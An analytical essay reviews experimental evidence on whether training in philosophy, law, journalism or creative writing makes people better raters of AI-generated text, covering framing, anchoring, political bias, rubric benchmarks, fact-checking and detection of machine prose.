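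The 2015 study had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants gave Switch an average of 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. The order affected philosophers' ratings about as much as other participants' ratings. The effect was no smaller for participants who were told to reflect, were familiar with the trolley problem or reported expertise. The study was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between the groups.

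Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people, and participants choose between a programme that will save 200 of them for certain and one with a one in four chance of saving all 800. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the programmes were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when the same programmes were described by how many would die. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%.

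The 2015 study did not reproduce the shift in principles. Philosophers accepted the doctrine of the double effect 59% of the time after reading Switch first and 62% of the time after reading it second. The claim that philosophers invent principles after the fact is therefore much less secure than the claim that order and wording affect their verdicts. (A related effect did appear. The researchers varied whether the bystander pushed the victim or dropped him through a trapdoor, and this changed how philosophers judged a principle about harming people face to face.)

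### Replies in defence of philosophers

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) argue that defenders of philosophers' moral intuitions must show both that these intuitions differ from other people's and that they are less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors. In their experiment, philosophers and non-philosophers both judged a case differently depending on whether it was about themselves or someone else. The shifts were about equally large but went in opposite directions.

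Philosophers did a little better in later work. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases. In one scenario, a man on a pier can divert a shark away from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated the claim that he should do so. Half read that this "will result in the five swimmers being saved", and half read that it would result in the fisherman being killed. The wording had a significant effect on laypeople but not on philosophers. The disease scenario affected both groups.

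Across all five scenarios, the effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wiegmann acknowledged in the comments that the result for the shark scenario would not remain significant after correcting for having tested five effects, though he said he would bet on a successful replication. But Horvath and Wiegmann consider even a real advantage "cold comfort", because nobody can tell in advance which biases philosophers will resist. The gap they found between philosophers and laypeople was much smaller than one would expect between experts and novices in chess or mathematics.

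Some of these shifts may also be reasonable. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, and "600 people will die" that at least 600 will. The safe option would then be better in the first version than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, partly because philosophers who know these scenarios well should understand that the numbers are exact, yet they were just as susceptible.

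Another reply is that philosophers do their best work slowly. They compare many cases, build a theory and revise it after colleagues object, and judging a single case quickly doesn't test any of this. That seems a fair defence of philosophy as a discipline, but it's less helpful to recruiters. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman told participants to reflect, they typically spent 98 seconds on the first trolley case, and a rater may well have less time than that for a routine comparison.

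No participant in these experiments had to assess an argument, so the findings don't contradict the results on reasoning tests. Someone can be good at seeing whether a conclusion follows and still be easily swayed about which of two outcomes is worse. The experiments also compared philosophers mainly with other highly educated people, so they provide little evidence about whether education in general helps.

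Developers can show answers and prompts in random order, so that order effects partly cancel out across raters. Framing effects are harder to deal with because the framing is part of the answer. A chatbot that describes a risky treatment by its survival rate may get a better score than one that gives the death rate, and hiring philosophers as raters probably wouldn't prevent that.

### Recognising a philosopher's answers

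Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser ran an early test of whether philosophical knowledge helps people tell a philosopher's answers from a model's. They put ten philosophical questions to Daniel Dennett, a well-known philosopher of mind, and collected four answers to each from GPT-3, an OpenAI model they had trained further on Dennett's writings. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 425 participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People with no background in philosophy did little better than chance.

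*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, notes that the experts did less well than expected, but expertise clearly helped. That may be because the experts recognised Dennett's style or remembered his views, neither of which shows that they could judge whether an answer was well argued. GPT-3 is also several generations old, so the 51% is weak evidence of how experts would do against a current model.

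### Philosophers who write criteria

*MoReBench* is closer to the work that expert raters do now. For this paper, Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write rubrics for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Some were everyday problems, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. Others concerned an AI acting on its own, such as one that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. About 64% of the experts had doctorates, and the rest had a master's or bachelor's degree and relevant professional experience.

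For each dilemma, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, such as identifying the relevant considerations, explaining how they interact and avoiding harmful advice. The expert gave each criterion a weight from −3 to 3, and a second expert then reviewed and edited the rubric. Together, the rubrics contain 23,018 criteria.

Two experts also independently checked whether models' responses met the criteria, and agreed with a kappa of 0.75, much higher than most figures for experts judging AI answers in medicine or business. But they were only applying existing criteria. The project didn't measure how far two philosophers would agree about which criteria to include or how much weight to give them, because the second expert edited the first one's rubric instead of writing a separate one.

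A further test does suggest some disagreement. Other experts wrote careful 500-word analyses of 30 of the dilemmas, which scored about 0.54 on average out of a possible 1. The word limit may explain part of this, since 500 words leave little room for 20 or more points. But philosophers who reason well about a dilemma probably also differ in which considerations they raise.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that many of *MoReBench*'s criteria are faulty. *MoReBench* told its experts to write criteria that most good responses would meet and that didn't depend on one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 of the criteria against this rule and rewrite those that broke it, and had a second model review the changes. They changed 44% of the criteria. Some demanded too much at once, for instance by requiring a solution to be both "suitable and humane".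 The changes raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

The 44% may be too high, because language models made the judgements and GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three that Zhu and Lazar compared. The higher scores don't prove that the original criteria were wrong, since more general criteria are easier to meet. More general criteria also distinguish less between models. After the changes, the gap between the best and worst models fell from 11.7 points to 7.6. A developer who uses rubrics for training needs criteria that some answers fail, so a philosopher's strict criterion may be more useful than a general one, provided that it tests for the right thing.

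Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write their own rubrics. Rubrics from three leading models covered 84–89% of what the philosophers had included. But the rubrics from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%, so either listing moral considerations is easy or the model that checked the overlap counted matches too loosely. The philosophers' distinctive points more often concerned general duties and concrete consequences, such as effects on someone's career or on institutions, while the models more often added advice on how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions.

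Neither project asked people without philosophical training to write rubrics, so it is unclear whether philosophers write better ones than, say, nurses or thoughtful crowdworkers. If a small model can cover most of the philosophers' points, a developer might do better to have a model draft the rubric and pay philosophers to correct it.

### Judging reasoning and settling moral questions

*MoReBench* provides some evidence that philosophers can separate the quality of an argument from its conclusion. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for one choice and another group did the same for the opposite choice. Under the rubrics, the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which are not significantly different. Deliberately weaker arguments scored differently from good ones, so the rubrics didn't produce the same score for everything. Thirty cases are too few to rule out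 a small bias towards one side, but developers would want this kind of even-handedness from raters of moral answers.

Being able to judge both sides fairly doesn't give someone the authority to choose between them. Suppose a user asks whether to move a frail parent into a care home when the parent wants to stay at home. One answer says yes, because the parent would be safer there. A philosopher should notice that this assumes safety matters more than the parent's wishes, and could reasonably mark the answer down for not saying so. In Coyne's terms, that criticism is evidence, but deciding how much weight safety should get requires authority, which training in philosophy doesn't provide.

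Judging arguments can't always be separated from judging moral answers. Philosophers can rule out some conclusions, such as those that rest on a contradiction or ignore the parent's wishes entirely. Someone who believes that moral questions have true answers might also expect better reasoners to find them more often. That would be a much stronger argument for deferring to philosophers if they tended to agree. About 60% of the philosophers in the 2015 study accepted the doctrine of the double effect and 40% didn't, though philosophers have debated it for decades.

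## Does training in law make people better judges of AI text?

Lawyers usually start with a rule someone else wrote and work out whether it covers the facts of a case. Raters do much the same when they apply a developer's guidelines to an answer nobody foresaw when writing them. If practice with statutes and contracts carries over to rating, lawyers could rate answers well on any subject.

Lawyers also know the law, so they can notice when a chatbot states the wrong rule or invents a case. This is a reason to have them rate legal answers, but not travel advice or short stories. A recruiter who wants lawyers for general rating work has to rely on the claim that they reason better, or at least differently. The profession has long made that claim, though Spellman and Schauer (2012), in *Legal Reasoning*, say there is considerable debate about it.

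### Politically charged cases

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, asked American state judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public to rule on two cases as if they were judges. In one, the law forbade leaving "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people crossing the border illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers building a fence to keep such people out, and that they meant to drink the water themselves. The defendants' purpose has no bearing on whether a water container is junk, so it shouldn't have affected the verdict.

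The version of the case that members of the public read clearly affected their verdicts. Among those who favoured traditional authority and individual responsibility, 77% ruled against the aid workers and 41% against the construction workers. Among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, the figures were 52% and 74%. Among lawyers with these same outlooks, between 25% and 40% ruled against the defendants, whichever version they read.

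In the second case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre. Some participants read that the centre gave out information about abortion, and others read that it was religious and steered women away from abortion. The table combines the two cases and shows how much more likely people were to rule against the defendant when that verdict suited their values.

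| Group | People | Effect of values, in percentage points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 800 | 22 | ± 6 |
| Law students | 284 | 12 | ± 14 |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 | ± 14 |
| Judges | 253 | −5 | ± 12 |

The lawyers were probably less biased than the public, since the gap between them was 20 points with a margin of error of 16. But the data can't distinguish a bias of 5 points among the lawyers from no bias. The students' result is compatible with both no bias and as much bias as the public showed.

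Participants also rated the seriousness of various risks, including global warming and the legalisation of marijuana. On these questions, values divided lawyers and judges much as they divided the public. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect people from political bias only while they are doing legal reasoning. In their view, lawyers learn to recognise types of case and the features that matter in each, similar to how chess players learn to recognise positions.

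General reasoning ability doesn't explain the result well. Judges score above average on the Cognitive Reflection Test, but earlier research found that people who do well on such tests are more politically divided on issues like climate change. Professional work in general is a better alternative explanation. The typical member of the public in the study had some college education, and there was no comparison group of other professionals who apply written rules, such as accountants or civil servants. They might also have ignored the defendants' purpose, as the lawyers did.

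In an earlier study by Redding and Reppucci, which Kahan and colleagues discuss, politics affected whether law students would admit evidence about the death penalty, but not whether judges would. The judges' politics did affect whether they considered the death penalty constitutional. Kahan and colleagues don't count this as bias, because the constitutional question calls for a moral judgement. That is a fair defence of the judges, but guidelines that ask whether an AI's answer is harmful or disrespectful also call for moral judgement, so lawyers will presumably apply their own values when rating it.

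It is unclear how much of the lawyers' neutrality would carry over to rating. Suppose a developer's guidelines forbid one-sided answers on contested political questions, and a rater must decide whether an answer about border security breaks the rule. As in the littering case, the rater applies a written rule to new facts. But the rater's own view of border security may affect how one-sided the answer seems, and the lawyers were as divided as everyone else on questions of that kind.

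Legal habits could also mislead a rater. In the police case, the law punished officials who "knowingly" broke the rule on disclosure, and the officer hadn't known that the rule existed. The public split almost evenly on whether that excused him, while more than 80% of lawyers in the groups compared said it didn't. The lawyers probably drew on how courts tend to read such laws. People who write guidelines for chatbots may not have those conventions in mind, so a lawyer could read a guideline in a way its writers didn't intend. Hartmann's participants seem to have had a similar problem when their knowledge of grammar conflicted with the instructions.

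Developers could use the design of this experiment to test raters of any background. They could show half of the raters an answer that criticises a left-wing politician and the other half the same answer about a right-wing one, then see whether the scores depend on the raters' politics. They wouldn't need a trusted answer, because they only need to know that the politician's party shouldn't matter.

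### Irrelevant numbers

Lawyers seem to have no such protection against anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe an experiment in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand and then decided on a sentence. A computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months, although the crime was the same. One way to express the size of the effect is:

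`anchoring = difference in sentences / difference in demands = 8 / 22 = 0.36`

A value of 0 would mean that the judges ignored the demand, and a value of 1 would mean that their sentences changed by as much as the demand did. These judges' sentences changed by a little over a third as much as the demand.

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack ruled out the possibility that a student's demand influenced judges only because they thought it contained some information. They told some legal professionals that the demand was random, and had others produce it by throwing dice. The sentences still moved towards the demand, and expertise and experience did not reduce the effect. Palo Alto University quotes an analysis that found similar anchoring in civil and criminal cases, with somewhat weaker effects in criminal ones.

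This is consistent with the result on political bias, because choosing a prison sentence is a different task from interpreting a statute. A lawyer can give reasons why a water container is or isn't junk, but there is rarely a reason for a sentence of 20 months rather than 22. Scoring a chatbot's answer from 1 to 7 is more like sentencing, since a rater may be unable to say why an answer deserves a 5 and not a 6. Comparing two answers doesn't involve a number, so it should leave less room for anchoring.

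The experiments suggest that hiring lawyers won't prevent anchoring, though they don't show that lawyers are easier to anchor than other people. Some of OpenAI's contractors review other contractors' work, and a reviewer who sees the first rater's score may drift towards it. A developer could hide that score until the reviewer has given their own.

### What law students learn

Law, like philosophy, may attract people who already reason well, so a fair test has to measure how much students improve. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) tested University of Michigan graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the start of their first year and retested them two years later.

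Some of the questions tested conditional reasoning, which means working out what would break a rule of the form "if p, then q". In a well-known example, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Few people correctly choose A and 7, the two cards that could break the rule, since the A could have an odd number on the back and the 7 could have a vowel.

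Raters face the same kind of problem. Suppose the guidelines require any answer that states a legal deadline to name the law that sets it. A rater looking for violations needs to check answers that state a deadline and answers that name no law. Answers that name the right law can't break the rule, so the rater doesn't need to check them for deadlines.

Other questions tested statistical and methodological reasoning. One described a claim that the bald eagle population was growing, based on a 35% increase in sightings during an annual bird watch. A careful reader would ask whether sightings of other birds had risen too, since more people might have been watching.

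The table shows the students' average gains over two years, in standard deviations of the individual gains. Each figure is the paper's t statistic divided by the square root of the number of students.

| Field | Students | Conditional reasoning | Statistical and methodological reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 77 | 0.33 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Medicine | 87 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Psychology | 24 | 0.47 | 1.10 |
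| Chemistry | 18 | no significant gain | no significant gain |

Law students got better at conditional reasoning, perhaps because law is full of conditional permissions and obligations. Practice with the test probably doesn't explain the gain, because about 80 law students who took it twice for a separate check did no better the second time. But the evidence is not very strong. When Lehman and colleagues compared separate groups of first-year and third-year law students, the third-years did not score significantly higher. The amount of improvement also didn't differ significantly among the four fields, so the study doesn't establish that law improves conditional reasoning more than chemistry does.

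Raters may not need law school to get this benefit. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which brief instruction about obligations made people better at such problems, although a whole course in logic had not. A developer could presumably include such a lesson in its rater training.

For general rating work, law students' lack of a clear gain in statistical and methodological reasoning may matter more. Chatbots are often asked whether a diet works or a policy has reduced crime, and a good rater of those answers has to notice weak evidence. On this measure, the case for hiring psychology graduates is much stronger than the case for hiring law graduates, though even a psychology degree is a rough guide. When the researchers repeated the study at the University of California, Los Angeles, psychology students gained less because more of them were in areas such as physiological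 psychology, where reasoning scores hardly improved. The repeat study did not include law students, so the results for law come from one university.

### Legal advice and lay confidence

The case for using lawyers as raters is stronger when the answers are about law, because laypeople's trust in legal advice may have little to do with whether it is correct.

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, based on the kind people ask online. ChatGPT-4o and three lawyers, each a specialist in one of the areas, answered them. Laypeople in the UK then read nine answers from the model and nine from the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each one.

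| Participants | Average for the model | Average for the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people not told who wrote the advice | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 78 people not told, in a second experiment | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| 50 people told who wrote the advice | 7.42 | 7.30 (difference not significant) |

The preference for the model was small but appeared in both blind tests. If the differences between each person's average ratings for the model and for the lawyers follow a bell curve, about 71% of participants in the first blind test and 64% in the second rated the model's advice higher overall. They may have been responding to its style. In a third experiment, 110 people could tell the model's advice from the lawyers' more often than chance.

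One of the questions shows how a layperson and a lawyer could reach different verdicts. The person asking is putting up a coloured metal fence, but the council has refused planning permission and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT cited sections of two Acts, advised the person to comply to avoid fines, and recommended consulting a professional. The lawyer answered that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that its colour and material don't matter unless the property is listed or lies in a conservation area or national park.

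If the lawyer is right, ChatGPT may have told this person to give in to a demand that the council had no power to make. A layperson would have trouble noticing the omission. ChatGPT's answer sounds official and recommends a clear course of action, and someone who wants to know what to do next could well prefer it. (The lawyer's answer doesn't explain what to do about the refusal, which is a fair reason to mark it down.)

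In another example, similar to the invented statute in the tenant's case, a user asked ChatGPT about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted the name and described the offence as causing an unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer worked out that the user probably meant section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which is about breaking the traffic orders for a particular road. Some laypeople might have looked up the name, but most would probably not have thought to.

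The lay ratings are still useful to a developer. In Coyne's terms, they are evidence of how the public reacts to legal advice, and correct advice does little good if nobody feels able to follow it. One lawyer answered a tenant's question about keeping a dog by discussing deeds of variation and a Supreme Court ruling, while ChatGPT's answer mentioned a housing charity that could help. A developer could follow Coyne's advice to split the task by asking lawyers whether an answer is correct and laypeople whether they know what to do next.

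### Lawyers who write criteria

Lawyers can record their knowledge in a rubric. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), the data company Scale AI recruited 182 professionals to write 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with rubrics for grading the answers. Everyone who worked on the 500 legal tasks had an American law degree or its equivalent abroad. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10, and an answer fails if it misses a point weighted 8 or higher.

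In the fence case, a lawyer using this scale might give 9 points for explaining that a fence within the height limits needs no permission, 6 for listing the exceptions and 3 for warning that the council can penalise a breach. ChatGPT's answer mentions penalties but omits the main rule. It mentions conservation areas, but not as an exception to that rule, so a strict grader would give it only the 3 points for penalties, out of 18. A layperson who thought the same answer was clear and sounded official might give it 8 out of 9.

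The best model scored 0.50 out of 1 on *PRBench*'s legal tasks, while lay participants in the British study gave ChatGPT-4o's advice over 7 out of 9 on average. The lawyers' criteria were therefore much harder to satisfy than the lay participants were. This comparison is only rough, because the questions and models were different and newer models probably score higher on *PRBench*.

The project also tested how consistently people and models apply the criteria. On 101 tasks, two experts' grades agreed with a kappa of 0.589. Of the three AI models tested as graders, two agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (0.603 and 0.605), and the third agreed less (0.535). This suggests that a developer who has paid lawyers to write a good rubric gains little by also paying them to apply it. Careful laypeople might also do well, because Akyürek and colleagues told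 the experts to put all the information a grader would need into each criterion, but the test compared only experts and models.

As with *MoReBench*, it is unclear how much two experts would agree on what belongs in a rubric. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but they judged finished rubrics rather than writing their own.

A law degree alone is also too broad a qualification for this work. *PRBench*'s questions cover 114 countries and territories and 47 American jurisdictions, and the rules on fences or deposits vary between them. Its experts had to pass an assessment and a CV check, and they wrote only about topics that matched their expertise. Recruiters would lose much of the advantage of legal training if they hired lawyers without matching them to the questions, for example by giving a divorce lawyer from Texas questions about English planning law.

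Lawyers have to check AI text even when they know the subject. Schneiders and colleagues recall the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer suing an airline relied on precedents that a chatbot had invented. A careful layperson with a legal database could check whether a case exists. Legal training becomes useful when the case is real and the rater has to decide whether it supports the chatbot's claim.

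## Does experience in journalism or editing make people better judges of AI text?

Journalists check facts as part of their job, so they might catch an invented court case without knowing any law. Many also edit other people's prose, and some may be good at recognising text that a chatbot wrote. Checking claims, judging prose and recognising machine-written text are separate skills, and a rating task may require all of them or none.

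Several journalists who train AI models described their work to the Reuters Institute. They generally thought AI could handle routine sports scores and press releases but couldn't fully replicate the creativity, judgement and human perspective that are central to journalism. However, people in any profession have a reason to think their judgement is hard to replace, and these interviews can't show whether journalists rate AI text better than other people do.

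### Fact-checkers, historians and students

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people judge websites and search for information while thinking aloud. Ten were professional fact-checkers, ten were historians at universities and colleges, and 25 were first-year students at Stanford. The historians all had doctorates, while seven of the fact-checkers had only a bachelor's degree.

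In one task, participants compared articles about bullying on the websites of two American medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500, split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker considered the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

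Another task used minimumwage.com, which presents itself as a project of a nonpartisan research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the site and the institute. In the last task, participants had five minutes to find out who had paid for a lawsuit against teachers' job protections.

| Task | Highest possible score | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
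|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the College's site | 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judge the Academy's site | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Find out who is behind minimumwage.com | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Find out who paid for the lawsuit | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The historians' mistakes are the most interesting part for anyone hiring raters. Seven of the ten commented on the list of references under the College's article, and several took it as a sign that the site was trustworthy. One historian looked for the name of the lawsuit's funder in a primary source, as historians learn to do, and spent nearly three minutes on a court document that didn't include it.

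The groups were small and differed in age as well as profession, with the fact-checkers averaging 34 years old and the historians 47. The tasks also resembled fact-checkers' daily work, and newsrooms presumably keep the people who do it well. Two of the historians worked much as the fact-checkers did. Still, luck is unlikely to explain why all ten fact-checkers got a perfect score on the first task.

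The result is about a narrow occupation within journalism. A recruiter who asks for "journalism experience" will also get sports reporters, columnists and film critics, and the study doesn't show that these groups check websites better than historians do.

### How lateral reading works

Most of the historians and students read vertically, which means that they stayed on a site and judged it by its contents and appearance. The fact-checkers read laterally, which means that they left the site to find out what others said about it. They worked roughly like this:

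1. Glance at the page and leave. The fact-checkers spent an average of 32 seconds on the College's article before going elsewhere.
2. Open new browser tabs and search for the organisation behind the page, without relying on its description of itself.
3. Read through the search results before clicking on any of them. One fact-checker spent nearly 20 seconds on this. Wineburg and McGrew call it "click restraint".
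4. Compare several independent sources. The fact-checkers visited six sites on average before deciding who was behind minimumwage.com.
5. Return to the original page and read it with that knowledge.

One fact-checker left the College's article after eight seconds, read about the organisation on Wikipedia, and came back a little over a minute later. He then noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out" and realised it was an argument against protecting gay pupils in particular. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

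Wineburg and McGrew didn't test whether people can learn lateral reading from lessons, although their group planned to try some in Californian colleges. Parts of it look easy to teach, such as how to search for a site's name. One historian tried to read laterally but failed because she typed the name as separate words without quotation marks and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Knowing which sources to trust probably takes longer to learn. A developer could test whether lessons help by training half of a group of raters and then giving everyone the same answers with planted errors.

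A rater would look up the claims and sources in a chatbot's answer, since it has no hidden owner to investigate. For the tenant's question, the rater would search for the statute cited in answer B and find that no legal database lists it. A rater who took the citation as a sign of quality would repeat the historians' mistake. Project Lily's focus on answers without sources makes sense only if the contractors also check the sources that other answers cite.

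This skill can affect ratings only if raters are allowed to leave the page to check claims and have time to do so. The fact-checkers took almost three and a half minutes on average to trace minimumwage.com to the public relations firm. If a developer pays for only one minute per comparison, a fact-checker will have to judge by appearances, as other raters do. The guidelines must also penalise false claims heavily enough to outweigh good style.

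### When a crowd can replace a fact-checker

Developers could also ask several laypeople and average their judgements. *How the Wisdom of Crowds Could Fight Facebook's Fact-Checking Problem* (Allen and Rand, 2021) describes a county fair competition to guess the weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton found that the average guess was one pound off, closer than any individual guess.

As with preference data, using more people reduces individual errors but not shared ones. If k people rate an item, the typical error of their average is:

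`error of the average = sqrt(shared error² + individual error² / k)`

Suppose laypeople rate the accuracy of claims on a scale from 1 to 7, with individual errors of about 2 points and a shared error of half a point. One person will typically be off by 2.1 points, and the average of ten people by 0.8. A fact-checker who is typically off by 0.7 points is about as accurate as the average of 17 laypeople. But if the shared error is a full point, the average of any number of laypeople will be less accurate than the fact-checker.

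*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared professional fact-checkers with crowdworkers on 207 articles from Facebook, which had selected for content that was widely shared, about civic or health topics, or likely to be misleading. Three fact-checkers researched each article. The 1,128 American crowdworkers each rated 20 articles after seeing only the headline and opening sentences, taking about 36 seconds per article. The researchers then formed crowds of different sizes, giving Democrats and Republicans equal weight.

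The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When crowdworkers could see an article's publisher, the average rating of eight of them correlated with the average of the three fact-checkers at 0.58, which wasn't significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 crowdworkers, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match fact-checkers' performance.

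That is a little generous, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings contains less random error than one fact-checker's ratings and so is easier to agree with. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with one another, the fourth's ratings would correlate with their average at about 0.72. Four experienced political journalists also rated the same articles, and their average correlated with the fact-checkers' at 0.81. Four journalists therefore matched the fact-checkers' average considerably better than 22 laypeople did. Much larger crowds probably wouldn't close the gap, since the crowd had mostly stopped improving at 26 people.

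The laypeople still did well, considering that they read only a headline and opening. Given one article that most of the three fact-checkers had called true and one that most hadn't, a group of 26 laypeople would rate the first higher 86% of the time. This rose to at least 90% when the fact-checkers were unanimous and fell to between 74% and 78% when they weren't. Ten lay ratings cost about 90 cents per article, while a fact-checker who spent half an hour on it at $50 an hour would cost $25.

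*Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reviews further research that supports using crowds. Three of the four people who wrote it also worked on the 2021 study, so support from an independent team would be more persuasive.

Crowds may do worse with chatbot answers than with the Facebook headlines. Most of the headlines made implausible claims, which laypeople can reject using common sense. A chatbot's false statements often sound reasonable, so laypeople of all political views are likely to make the same mistake about them.

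A developer can therefore replace a fact-checker with a crowd when laypeople already know enough to judge a claim and mostly make different mistakes from one another. Individual skill matters more when only one or two people see each answer. Allen and colleagues warn that individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well. They also found that choosing people who knew more about politics roughly halved the number needed to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement, but made no significant difference to a crowd of 26. A journalist's knowledge of public affairs could likewise reduce the number of raters needed.

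### Writers and general readers on AI prose

Writing quality can't be checked against an outside source, so evidence on editing skill has to come from people's preferences. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Three language models were given the same instructions. The writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human and AI passages, choosing the one closer to the author's style or the one that was better written. They weren't told which passages were AI-generated, and the writers never judged their own work.

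The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage. The figures for the prompted models were converted from the paper's odds ratios.

| Question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models: closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
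| Prompted models: better written? | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model: closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned model: better written? | 58% | 70% |

With the prompted models, writers preferred the human passages and general readers preferred the AI's, so the preference a developer learned would have depended on which group it hired. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, general readers more strongly.

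Clichés explain part of the change. The writers tended to reject passages that detection software identified as AI text, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of that tendency. General readers didn't penalise such passages. The software flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned model's, and the writers' aversion largely disappeared after fine-tuning. The three features of style that the researchers measured accounted for only about a quarter of the aversion, so most of it remains unexplained.

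The writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On the quality of the prompted models' passages, the writers' kappa was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. The general readers agreed on little more than half of the pairs, so a developer would need many of them to get a reliable judgment of one passage.

The writers might have been applying a real standard of good writing, or a taste they had acquired in similar programmes. They also had more reason to concentrate, because they received $75 for ten judgements of quality, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. The writers' preference for the fine-tuned model suggests that they weren't simply favouring human authors, though they may not have realised that a model wrote those passages.

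None of this directly tests journalists or editors. A novelist may care about voice, while a news editor cares about clarity and getting to the point. When writers and editors marked student essays alongside people from other professions in 1961, they didn't form a distinct school of thought. The newer study also used models from 2024, and later models may have different faults.

Writers' judgement is an advantage only if the developer wants what writers value, such as fewer clichés in fiction. If the developer wants to know what the public enjoys reading, general readers are better evidence. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. An editor who disagrees may have excellent taste but would be poor at predicting what that majority likes. For routine requests, such as an email to a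 landlord, the literary preferences of either group may not matter much.

### Recognising machine-written text

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked freelancers to tell AI-written articles from articles in American newspapers and magazines. They had models write a counterpart to each human article from its headline, subtitle and length. Participants read the articles in sets of 60, half of them by AI, and explained each decision. Nobody told them which answers were right.

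Five people took part at first. Four rarely or never used language models for writing and did about as well as random guessing. The fifth edited AI text every day and made almost no mistakes. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth person's, and all four also did well.

| Group | People | AI articles identified | Human articles wrongly flagged | Average confidence, out of 5 |
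|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users of language models for writing | 5 | 93% | 3% | 4.4 |
| Others | 4 | 57% | about 52% | 4.0 |

The frequent users scored about 3.3 on the sensitivity measure for planted errors, and the others scored about 0.1. Both groups felt confident, so a recruiter couldn't have found the good detectors by asking people how confident they were. The majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on only one of 300 articles over five rounds.

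The frequent users knew which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". The others took any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and thought that models make more grammatical errors than people, when they make fewer. Some of the frequent users' clues came close to newsroom knowledge, such as that human writers keep repeating "says" while models more often use "notes" or "explains".

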